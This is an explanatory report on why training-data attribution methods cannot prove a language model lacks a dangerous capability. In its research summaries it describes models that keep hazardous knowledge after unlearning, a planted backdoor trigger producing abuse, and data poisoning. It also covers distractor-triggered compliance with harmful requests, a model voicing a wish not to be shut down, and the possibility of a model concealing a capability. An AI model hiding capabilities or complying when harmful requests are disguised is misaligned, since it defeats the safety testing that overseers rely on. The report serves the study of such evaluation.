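# Why training-data attribution cannot show that a model's capability has no support in its data

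## What does training-data attribution measure, and what would a claim of absence say?

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for tracing a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. Each method takes some behaviour of the trained model, such as its answer to a question, and scores each training example by how much it contributed. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled data, debug models and choose better training text. A more ambitious use is to argue that a model has *not* learned something because a search of its data found no possible source for it.

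Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new language model has learned anything dangerous about chemistry. She asks it chemistry questions and runs an attribution tool over the training corpus. For each answer, the tool returns the twenty highest-scoring documents. They are textbook chapters, lecture notes and a forum thread about balancing equations. None of them is alarming, so she concludes that the model learned nothing dangerous from the data.

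Her conclusion doesn't follow, partly because of what the scores estimate. Better tools may fix some of that problem, but the inference would be logically invalid even if the scores were perfect.

### How an influence score works

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The training loss on a piece of text measures how badly the model predicts that text. It is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that come next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training means repeatedly computing gradients on batches of text and moving the parameters in the opposite direction.

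The query is what the developer wants to trace, here a chemistry question and the model's answer. The developer measures the model's loss on that answer. A document's leave-one-out effect is the change in this loss when the developer deletes the document, retrains the model and measures again. If the loss goes up, the document was helping the model produce the answer.

Nobody computes leave-one-out effects for a whole pretraining corpus, since every document would cost a full training run. Influence functions, a technique from the robust statistics of the 1970s that Koh and Liang carried over to deep learning in 2017, put calculus in place of the retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the derivation in full, and its idea is simple enough. Instead of deleting a document $z$ from a corpus of $n$, turn its weight in the training objective up or down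 by a small amount $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ nothing has changed, and at $\epsilon = -1/n$ the document is gone. A model at the minimum of its training loss is in balance: the gradients of all the documents cancel out. Changing one document's weight upsets the balance by $\epsilon$ times that document's gradient, and the parameters have to shift until it holds again. How far they shift depends on how sharply the loss curves. Multiply the shift by the query's gradient and the result is the change in the query's loss. With the sign arranged so that a positive score means the document supported the answer, the influence score of $z$ on a query $q$ is

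$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

and $\mathcal{I}(z,q)/n$ estimates how much the loss on the answer would rise without the document. (Koh and Liang had the sign the other way round, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so anyone comparing papers has to check.)

The example gradient on the right is the direction in which the document pulled on the parameters. The query gradient on the left identifies the parameters that matter for this answer. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Curvature is high in directions that the corpus tightly constrains, and the inverse shrinks their share of the score. In directions that few documents constrain, one document can move the parameters a long way, and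 the inverse enlarges their share.

An invented example with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose one parameter controls the layout of an answer and the other controls its chemistry. Many documents constrain layout and few constrain chemistry, so the curvature is 4 for the layout parameter and 0.5 for the chemistry parameter. The query's gradient is (2, 1).

| Document | Gradient (layout, chemistry) | Product with query gradient, no curvature | Influence score |
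|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz page in question-and-answer form | (4, 0) | 8 | 2 × ¼ × 4 = 2 |
| Textbook chapter on reaction rates | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 × ¼ × 1 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Web page with wrong formulas | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2 |

The textbook chapter ranks first when the curvature is included, but without it the quiz page does, because it looks like the query. The page of wrong formulas has a negative score because it made the answer less likely. In a corpus of a million documents, removing the textbook chapter should raise the loss on the answer by 2.5 millionths. The developer's tool ranks documents by this kind of quantity.

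### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique lowest point, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Regularised logistic regression satisfies this assumption, but neural networks have many minima, training usually stops before it reaches any of them, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant along the diagonal (damping) so that an inverse exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the practical reason for such changes, reporting that the original form performs poorly.

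An influence estimate measures something different from the true leave-one-out effect. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between them into five parts. Three of these, which make up most of the gap, are differences in the quantity being estimated. Retraining from a fresh start ends somewhere different from continuing from the finished model. Damping holds the parameters near where they were. Training had also not converged, so further training would have moved the model even if no document had been removed. The other two parts are errors in the ordinary sense, and they were small. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, and the numerical solver is inexact.

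To test influence estimates against retraining, Bae and colleagues trained small networks, deleted one random example, retrained, and repeated this twenty times per network. The estimates agreed well with retraining for logistic regression. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and actual change in test loss ran from −0.55 to 0.45 when retraining started from scratch, so the estimates were close to useless for predicting the effect of retraining. The same estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with a different target, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the finished model and pushes it to do worse on the one example, while penalising any change in its predictions on the training data or in its parameters.

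These were small models, and the only language model among them had two layers. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues adopted this reading for much larger language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), and *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates it: the practical formula gives the exact influence on this other object, so it should not be treated as an approximation of the leave-one-out effect.

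The difference may not matter much to someone looking for influential documents, but it matters a lot to someone arguing from a low score. A low score suggests that nudging the finished model away from this document, while keeping everything else nearly fixed, would barely change the answer. The developer would like to conclude that a model trained without the document would answer just as well, but the correlations above give little support for that. The estimate doesn't extend to larger removals either, since the error of the linear estimate rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the training set.

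Training without a given document can produce many different models, because the starting values and the order of batches are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the effect of removing an example as a change in the distribution of models. In a small regression problem, they found a data point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but greatly widened the spread between runs. Similarly, a document might affect whether some runs acquire a capability while leaving the average about the same. The paper also gives influence functions a stronger theoretical basis by deriving them, without assuming a single minimum, as the long-training limit of a method that differentiates through the training run.

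Even the repaired formula takes too much computation to use directly, since the matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. Three approximations recur in work on language models. Gradient similarity ignores the curvature and scores a document by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses the gradients, estimates the curvature from their correlations, and scales every gradient to the same length so that documents with unusually large ones don't dominate the results. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer's block of the matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices and then corrects the scale along each direction.

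Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and a version of EK-FAC without the final correction on GPT-2-type models trained with and without particular kinds of sentence. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant to the behaviour being studied, so the scores can find relevant examples regardless of the theory behind them.

### Documents that shaped an answer and documents that agree with it

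The developer was looking for pages with dangerous content, but an influence ranking sorts pages by how strongly they influenced the model's output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Contributive attribution looks for the training sources that strongly influenced the model to produce an output. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support the output's content, whether or not they are in the training data. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with the same figure corroborates the answer even if the model was never trained on that page. In this report, training-data attribution means the contributive kind.

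A document can agree with an output but contribute little to producing it, or contribute a lot without agreeing with it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that takes an answer from one of the open OLMo models and finds the stretches of it that appear word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, in under five seconds on average. The paper warns against reading these matches as causes of the output, or even as evidence in its favour.

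A document can also influence an output without agreeing with it or even covering the same subject. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examines a response expressing a wish not to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared strings such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise irrelevant. For a 52-billion-parameter model, they concerned survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. For a math word problem, the smaller model's top sequence shared the word "clip" with the query and little else. Chang and colleagues similarly found that many passages that influenced a model's answers to factual questions never stated the fact, but instead strengthened the model's expectations about names, common entities and the kind of answer the question calls for.

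A model may learn something it needs for a dangerous answer from a page that looks unremarkable. A developer who reads the page and dismisses it as harmless has judged its content instead of its effect on the model, which is what she wanted to know.

### Three claims of absence

"The data taught the model nothing dangerous" can mean at least three things:

- No document in the corpus states X, where X is some dangerous fact or procedure.
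- No set of documents supports the capability. That is, there is no collection of documents, small or large, whose removal would weaken the capability or take it away.
- The model lacks the capability.

Searching the text is a better way to find out whether any document states X than ranking documents by influence. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the query's words, beat their own method at finding passages that contain a given fact, so a page that states X can rank well below the last result the developer read. Exact matching, however, can miss a source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke the match, and on longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. Exact matching would presumably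 also miss a procedure written in different notation or another language. Scoring every document takes a lot of compute, so researchers often score only a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, drew five million sentences from a corpus of billions of tokens. Text outside the sample could not appear in the results.

The ranking is even further from showing that no set of documents supports the capability, which is a much larger claim. It scores each document separately. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that adding up document scores doesn't give the effect of a group. They also point out that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing part of the data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another. Suppose the corpus holds two copies of the only page that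 explains some reaction, and either copy is enough to learn from. Without one copy, the model still learns the reaction from the other. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing both would remove the capability.

A ranking always puts some document at the top, even if none supports the capability. TrackStar scales gradients to equal length, so its scores measure alignment on a scale from −1 to 1 and no longer estimate how much the loss would change. Even uniformly low scores therefore don't show that removing the documents would make no difference.

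A language model gets nearly all its capabilities from training. Without the corpus, it would be a network of random numbers that can't do any chemistry. So if the model has the capability, some set of documents supports it, even if that set is the whole corpus. To show that no set supports it, the developer would have to show that the model lacks the capability. That is what she hoped to infer from the data, so the search can't replace testing the model.

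An experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that a model may be able to do X even if no document states X. They picked facts a model had learned that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Then they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if that one was not too common, and trained a new model on the rest. On facts that had reasonable support in the original corpus, accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent with one corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent with Wikipedia. Random guessing would score about 0.1 per cent or less.

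The net figures understate the losses, because the filtered model also got a few facts right that the original model had got wrong. With the first corpus, the original model got 18.8 per cent of 601 facts right, or about 113, and the filtered model lost 52 of them. It still got more than half of them right, after a determined attempt to delete every sentence that could have stated them. The filter may well have missed some of those sentences, since entities go by many names and the matching probably didn't catch them all. But a developer who filters a real corpus for dangerous chemistry faces the same problem, and would have no list of entity pairs to work from.

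The claim about the model is the one that matters for safety. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, whatever it might be inclined to do. A finding about training documents supports that argument only to the extent that it is evidence of the model lacking the capability.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

Suppose the developer suspects that forty pages on some synthesis route support the model's capability. She removes them and retrains, and the new model does clearly worse on questions about that route. If she repeats the runs enough times to rule out luck, she has shown that some data supports the capability, because that claim needs only one set of documents and one query. The retraining confirms the claim by itself, even if the attribution method that pointed her to the pages was approximate or would have missed a hundred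 others.

Let $\Delta(S, q)$ be how much worse the model does on query $q$ after training without the set $S$. A claim of presence requires $\Delta(S, q) > 0$ for only *some* $S$ and *some* $q$, whereas a claim of absence requires $\Delta(S, q) \le 0$ for *every* $S$ and *every* $q$ that would reveal the capability. Three documents form seven non-empty sets, but the 365 million passages in the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched form so many that the number of sets has about 110 million digits. Exact leave-one-out effects for every passage would cover only 365 million of those sets.

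Testing a few large sets of training data instead of many small ones cannot show that a capability has no support anywhere, because the largest set is the whole corpus, and removing it removes every capability the model has. Testing large sets can still be informative. If a developer removes everything on a subject and the model keeps the capability, the capability must also have support elsewhere. But a null result for a large set doesn't show that the smaller sets inside it had no effect. If some pages in the set raised the model's score and others lowered it, removing them all can leave the score unchanged.

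Covering the range of queries is at least as difficult, and the developer has hardly begun. She traced only the answers the model gave to the questions she asked. If the model can do something dangerous only when someone words the request differently, or after a little further training, then none of her queries was about that capability, and there was no reason for the documents behind it to rank highly for any of them. To trace the capability, she would first have to decide what output to trace, even though nobody has yet seen the model use it.

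## Can attribution be run on a capability the model has not shown?

An unelicited capability is one the model has but hasn't shown in any test so far, so the developer has no answer to trace.

A language model assigns a probability to every string of text, including text it would almost never produce. The developer can therefore write the dangerous answer herself, place it after the question and measure the model's loss on it. That loss has a gradient no matter who wrote the answer, so the attribution tool can rank documents by how much they raised the answer's probability.

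The reply is strong, because the probability of an answer can change without any visible change in the model's behaviour. Suppose a few hundred pages raised that probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. The model would still almost never give the answer, but influence scores could detect the increase. If the developer removed those pages, retrained the model and saw the probability fall again, she would have good evidence that the data supports something nobody has seen the model do.

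A developer can run attribution on a capability the model hasn't shown, but it is much less clear what they learn if the search finds nothing alarming.

### Writing the answer for the model

A developer has to know an answer before she can trace it. She can easily supply a historical date, and she can supply a published synthesis route if she employs a chemist. She can't supply an answer that is beyond her team's ability, such as a flaw in a program that no human has found. Most capabilities also have many right answers. Two working programs for the same task may have hardly a line in common, and the version she writes may be far from the one the model would produce. Matlin and colleagues make a similar point about benchmark scores, which sample one facet of a capability and don't define it, and an answer the developer writes herself samples even less.

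Her choice of words also affects the ranking. Suppose her answer has 100 tokens, of which 5 name reagents and temperatures and 95 are ordinary prose. At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. If $p$ is 0.9 for the prose and 0.01 for the chemistry, the prose contributes 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 and the chemistry about 5. This ignores the directions of the gradients, which matter a good deal, but it shows how documents from which the model learned to write instructions could outrank those from which it learned the reaction.

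*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov that the most influential examples in language tasks often shared many words with the test input. Matlin and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a small language model. The document scores did not distinguish between shared function words, odd tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages.

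The developer can reduce the problem by writing a second answer that is identical except for one wrong reagent, then tracing the difference between the two losses. This cancels much of the effect of the shared wording. She still has to know which reagent is right, and she is testing only one phrasing of one procedure.

Attribution is also harder to interpret when the model does no better than chance. Matlin and colleagues hold that near-chance accuracy limits attribution, though they give no measurements of how much. Their claim is plausible, because a model that picks the right option in a four-way question a quarter of the time has shown no success to explain. The tool will still rank the documents, since some of them happen to favour option B, but the developer can't easily tell whether the ranking reflects slight knowledge or an accident of formatting. The ranking may still be useful,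 because, as noted earlier, the probability a model gives the right answer can rise well before its accuracy does.

Refusals also complicate attribution. If the developer has trained the model to decline chemistry questions, her handwritten answer has a low probability partly because the model assigns a high probability to a refusal instead. The documents with the largest effect on the answer's probability may well be the ones that taught the model when to refuse, rather than the ones she is looking for, which taught it the chemistry.

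### Failing a test with the information still in the weights

None of this would matter much if a model that fails a test had nothing to trace. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, showed that a model can fail a test and still hold the information. They studied unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses some chosen piece of knowledge. Their definition of success is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information only if

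$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the fine-tuning facts give no clues to the test facts, any test facts the model got right were presumably still in its weights after unlearning.

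Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and three unlearning methods. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned model reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after both had the same fine-tuning. This held for historical dates, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and guessing alone scores about 25 per cent. If the original model scored 60 per cent, an unlearned model at 88 per cent of that would score about 53 and keep roughly four fifths of the margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

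The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2 per cent after the same attack, so there was little sign that the information had survived. Sometimes, then, a model that fails a test has also lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger also warn that their attack can't prove that information has been removed, since a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might defeat it. The attack also doesn't cover skills such as coding, which don't divide into independent facts.

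The pretraining result matters most to the developer. In those experiments the corpus hadn't changed and most of what the model had learned from it was still in the weights, but the model answered badly. An attribution run on those bad answers would have started from a misleading picture of what the model knew. Deeb and Roger intentionally made their models fail, so their figures don't measure how often a model that fails an ordinary test still has the knowledge. A failed test is even weaker evidence that a capability is absent if someone may have hidden it deliberately or the model may be concealing it.

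### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Perhaps the developer could avoid writing an answer at all. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Some traits, such as flattering the user, correspond fairly well to a direction in the space of these numbers. Kowal and colleagues use such a direction as the thing to be traced. For a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$ and an input $x$, let $f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x)$ be the strength of the concept in the activations $a_\ell(x)$. The score of a training example $z$ is then

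$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

This formula replaces the loss on an answer in the influence formula with the concept's strength. A training example scores highly if it made the concept more active, whether or not it made any particular words more likely.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the examples by their contribution to a trait, removed some from one end of the ranking and retrained. Another language model then rated the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

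Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest worked better than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions, across the datasets and both traits. Conversely, training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. A model trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an evil score near 1 per cent, while one trained on the selected part scored about ten times as high.

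The two methods rank different training data highest. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, and added remarks on identity checks, privacy and free speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by theme using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features. Ordinary influence functions ranked themes such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants highest, while Concept Influence ranked slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highest. These themes are better evidence than the scores. The paper reports that Concept Influence's top theme scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top theme under influence functions, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

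However, the developer still needs a query, which is the input $x$ in the formula. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers as $x$, choosing those that showed the trait most strongly, so the model had already displayed the behaviour they were tracing.

A cruder version needs no query. If one ignores the curvature and the way each input's activations depend on the parameters, the query $x$ drops out of the formula. With a further simplification, the score becomes the strength of the concept in the training example. Kowal and colleagues named this the vector filter. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170. On a set of real conversations between people and assistants, training on the 5 per cent of data that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of it, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of about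 2.3.

The filter needs no prompt, but it needs the direction $v$, which someone must find from examples of the concept. It also searches for the trait in the training text. When the training data consisted of faulty maths and the trait was evil, the filter sometimes failed completely to pick out the harmful examples, because wrong sums don't look evil even if training on thousands of them makes a model worse.

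One small experiment by Kowal and colleagues comes close to finding a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They fine-tuned a story-writing model of 33 million parameters to produce abuse whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Then, without giving the method the trigger, they compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, kept the new ones, and ranked the training data by those features. The ranking separated the responsible examples from the rest with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

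This shows that an auditor does not always need to know the behaviour first. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers had the model from just before the fine-tuning for comparison, the best result came from features learned on data that contained the trigger, and the planted behaviour was blatant. A capability from pretraining allows no such comparison, because the model from before pretraining is a random network and almost every feature in the finished model is new.

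### Searching for the query

Computer security researchers faced the problem of finding the right query before anyone applied attribution to large language models. In data poisoning, an attacker adds a few altered examples to a training set so that the model gets a particular input wrong. The defender has the data and the model but doesn't know which input the attacker targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tried to find that input from the pattern of influence scores.

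The method relies on the attacker being able to insert only a few training examples. In one of the attacks studied, the attacker had 50 poisoned sentences against more than 67,000 clean ones, so each poisoned sentence had to have a strong effect on the target. An ordinary input has many weak influences and very few strong ones, while a target has an unusual cluster of strong ones. The method computes the influence of every training example on each candidate input, then measures how far the highest scores lie above the median, relative to the normal spread. It ranks the candidates by the result.

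Hammoudeh and Lowd had to repair the scores before this could work. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The models always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, whereas models trained without the 150 images classified them almost at random, so those images were plainly responsible. Yet none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked them among its five highest scores, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The models had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was tiny, which made their gradients tiny too, and the gradient is a factor in the score. Scaling every gradient to the same length, as TrackStar also does, largely fixed the problem. An example can thus have a low raw score because the model has learned it thoroughly, so a low raw score does not show that the example had little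 influence.

The method searches only among inputs that the defender supplies, which Hammoudeh and Lowd define as those the defender is concerned enough about to analyse. If the true target isn't among them, the method will rank the others and return the most anomalous. It also relies on a few training examples having strong effects, as poisoned examples do. A capability that thousands of documents each support slightly may not leave that pattern.

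A more recent method starts with prompts from real users and doesn't require anyone to say what behaviour they are looking for. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) applied it to OLMo 2, a language model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They studied direct preference optimisation, a stage of training in which the model was trained to prefer one response over the other in each of 378,341 pairs.

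For each user prompt, Xiao and Aranguri ran the responses from before and after this stage through the earlier model. They subtracted the average activations to get a direction for how the behaviour had changed. They did the same with the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair. They then compared every prompt's direction with every pair's direction and clustered the rows and columns of the resulting table of similarities. This groups prompts whose answers changed in similar ways with the training pairs that pushed in that direction. A person then reads the clusters and decides what they are about.

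One cluster concerned bold type. On 500 random prompts, the later model used about six bold markers per response, up from about one. Another concerned greetings, which the later model answered at greater length. In a third, more serious cluster, the later model sometimes complied with some harmful requests that the earlier model refused, if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri call this distractor-triggered compliance. Standard safety tests would tend to miss it because they usually present the harmful request alone.

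Retraining confirmed the third finding. On 120 prompts with 100 responses each, the model from the normal pipeline gave harmful responses 7.63 per cent of the time. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced this to 2.86 per cent, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it to 1.66 per cent. Removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67 per cent. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the compliant response marked as the better one. This is strong evidence that the training data contained support for the behaviour, which nobody had specified beforehand.

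The method still depended on the prompts, because a row enters the table only if someone supplies its prompt, and the row is informative only if the two versions of the model respond differently. A capability from pretraining that neither version displays therefore does not show up in the table. Xiao and Aranguri drew eight further samples of 500 prompts and 500 training pairs, and the same clusters kept appearing. That shows the clusters are real, but repeated sampling is more likely to find common behaviours again than rare ones, and the paper describes its clusters only as the most prominent ones its reviewers could identify. Clean examples were hard to find even after they knew what they were looking for. They had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests, and only 150 triggered the behaviour in the later model while drawing no harmful response in the other conditions.

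Those 150 prompts were also a fair test of tracing an answer that a model never gave. The earlier model had produced no harmful response to any of them in 100 attempts, with or without the distractor. Xiao and Aranguri fed it the later model's harmful responses, measured the activations and averaged the differences into a single direction. When they added that direction to the earlier model's activations, it gave harmful responses to 29 per cent of requests with distractors. Adding a direction supplies no chemistry or other subject matter, so the earlier model must already have been able to write such responses. The mislabelled pairs had mainly made it more willing to. The ability itself probably came from earlier training data, which the method never scored. The harmful responses used to find the direction came from a model that had already misbehaved, and a developer has no such responses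 when no version of her model has shown the capability.

### How many prompts would be enough?

If the developer can't tell which prompt would reveal a capability, she can try many. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all prompts would reveal it and she draws $n$ prompts at random. The probability that she misses it every time is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - p)^n$$

If 1 prompt in 10,000 would reveal the capability and an evaluator tries 1,000, the probability that she never sees it, and so never runs attribution on it, is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.90. Eight samples of 500 prompts, as in the OLMo 2 study, would miss it with a probability of about 0.67. She would need about 30,000 prompts to reduce the risk to 5 per cent. A public service that handles a million prompts a day from the same distribution would receive about a hundred that reveal the capability each day.

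These figures assume that a suitable prompt always elicits the capability. Distractor-triggered compliance appeared in only 7.63 per cent of responses to suitable prompts. If the rare capability were equally unreliable and she sampled one response per prompt, she would need about 390,000 prompts for the same 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Sampling many responses per prompt would make her less likely to miss the capability on a suitable prompt, but it would not help her find such a prompt.

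The formula also holds only if the prompts are drawn independently from the population that matters. A thousand rewordings of forty questions are much closer to forty draws than to a thousand. Prompts collected from the public may include no expert questions, and then collecting more won't help. A specialist who suspects a particular weakness can do far better than random sampling. Once Xiao and Aranguri knew the pattern, they got 150 hits in 8,000 attempts, or about 1 in 53.

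Random sampling is the wrong model when someone is trying to bring the capability out. An attacker changes a prompt that nearly worked, tries again, and needs to succeed only once before he can share the result. Some image generators, for example, produce unsafe pictures almost only under adversarial prompts, so ordinary use gives a poor estimate of the risk. Other capabilities may appear only after a little fine-tuning. For those, $p$ is zero for every prompt the developer could try on the unmodified model, so she will miss the capability however many prompts she tries.

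## How can a capability rest on many documents when none of them stands out?

Even if a tester happens to find a prompt that brings out a worrying answer and runs the attribution tool on it, the list it returns may show her nothing of interest. A capability can have diffuse support, meaning that so many documents contribute to it that each one's share is very small.

### A million small contributions

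In the simplest case, the documents' effects just add up. Suppose a million documents together raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by 10, which makes the answer about 22,000 times more likely. If they contribute equally, each one adds

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00001$$

Retraining without one of the documents would lower the answer's probability by 0.001%, and retraining without twenty of them would lower it by 0.02%.

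If the scores were exact, the million documents would tie and their order would be arbitrary. But real scores contain errors. Suppose the corpus also holds 99 million documents that have no effect, and every score has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001, a hundred times the true effect of a supporting document. The twenty highest scores will then all be around 0.005 or more, about five hundred times what any document contributes. A document in the top twenty has about a 1.05 per cent chance of being one of the million, compared with 1 per cent for a document picked at random, so she should expect to find 0.2 supporting documents in her list. Reading further would hardly help, because the top 10,000 would contain about 104 supporting documents and a random 10,000 would contain 100.

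Averaging the scores of the million relevant documents would reduce the error to 0.000001, a tenth of the true effect, if the individual errors are independent. But she would need to know which documents to average, and she was using the ranking to find them.

The top of a real list also reflects some actual influence, because documents that shaped the answer's wording or layout can outrank the ones she is looking for even if the tool makes no errors.

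The error of 0.001 is invented, but errors in practice seem to be large. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to the approximations needed for large models, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, since a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues got better results for behaviours linked to a recognisable kind of sentence, which is an easier case than diffuse support.

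Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) point out in *LMD3* that data attribution implicitly assumes that the training examples responsible are a small part of the corpus. They dropped that assumption and instead measured density, by converting every training text into a vector and averaging how close all the vectors are to the query. When they added paraphrases of test questions to the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B, the density around those questions rose, and this density predicted the gain in accuracy.

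On a pretraining corpus of about 3.5 billion text segments, the results were less clear. When the density estimate counted only each query's nearest neighbours, the model predicted text slightly better where density was higher. When the estimate used a random sample of the corpus, the correlation reversed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that density can characterise both the presence and the lack of support. That seems optimistic, since density measures how much text resembles the query, and a capability can also depend on text that doesn't resemble it.

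### How concentrated is influence in practice?

Real support need not be as even as in the example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports the largest early measurements, on four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues scored more than 5 million training sequences and examined the 500 highest scores for each query. For most queries, a power law fitted these scores best, so very high scores were rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. For three queries, the fitted curve had an infinite standard deviation. A larger scan is therefore likely to find sequences that score well above any in a smaller one, and a developer who scores only a sample may miss the most influential documents.

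For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude because it ignores negative scores, and they suspect it understates the concentration. But 1 per cent of the 5 million sequences scanned is 50,000, too many to read, and the scan covered only part of the corpus.

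The individual scores were also small. The paper interprets a score of 1 as meaning that one more copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare for the 52-billion-parameter model, and none of the eight queries plotted had a sequence above 1, although the answers contained much more than one unit of information. Anthropic's summary therefore describes the influence as both concentrated and diffuse, since a small fraction of the data accounts for much of the total but no single sequence contributes much.

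Larger models seem to make the developer's problem harder. The paper prints a highly influential sequence, with its score, for the smallest and the largest model on several queries:

| Query | Score, 810 million parameters | Score, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to trade helpfulness against harmlessness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |
| A deliberately false answer about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
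| A word problem about selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| Completing a binary search program | 0.149 | 0.015 |

The score is lower for the larger model in every example, by a factor of 2 to 27. These are a few selected examples, and two of the large-model sequences ranked second or third. The smaller model may also have assigned some of the answers a lower probability, which would leave more room for a single document to raise it.

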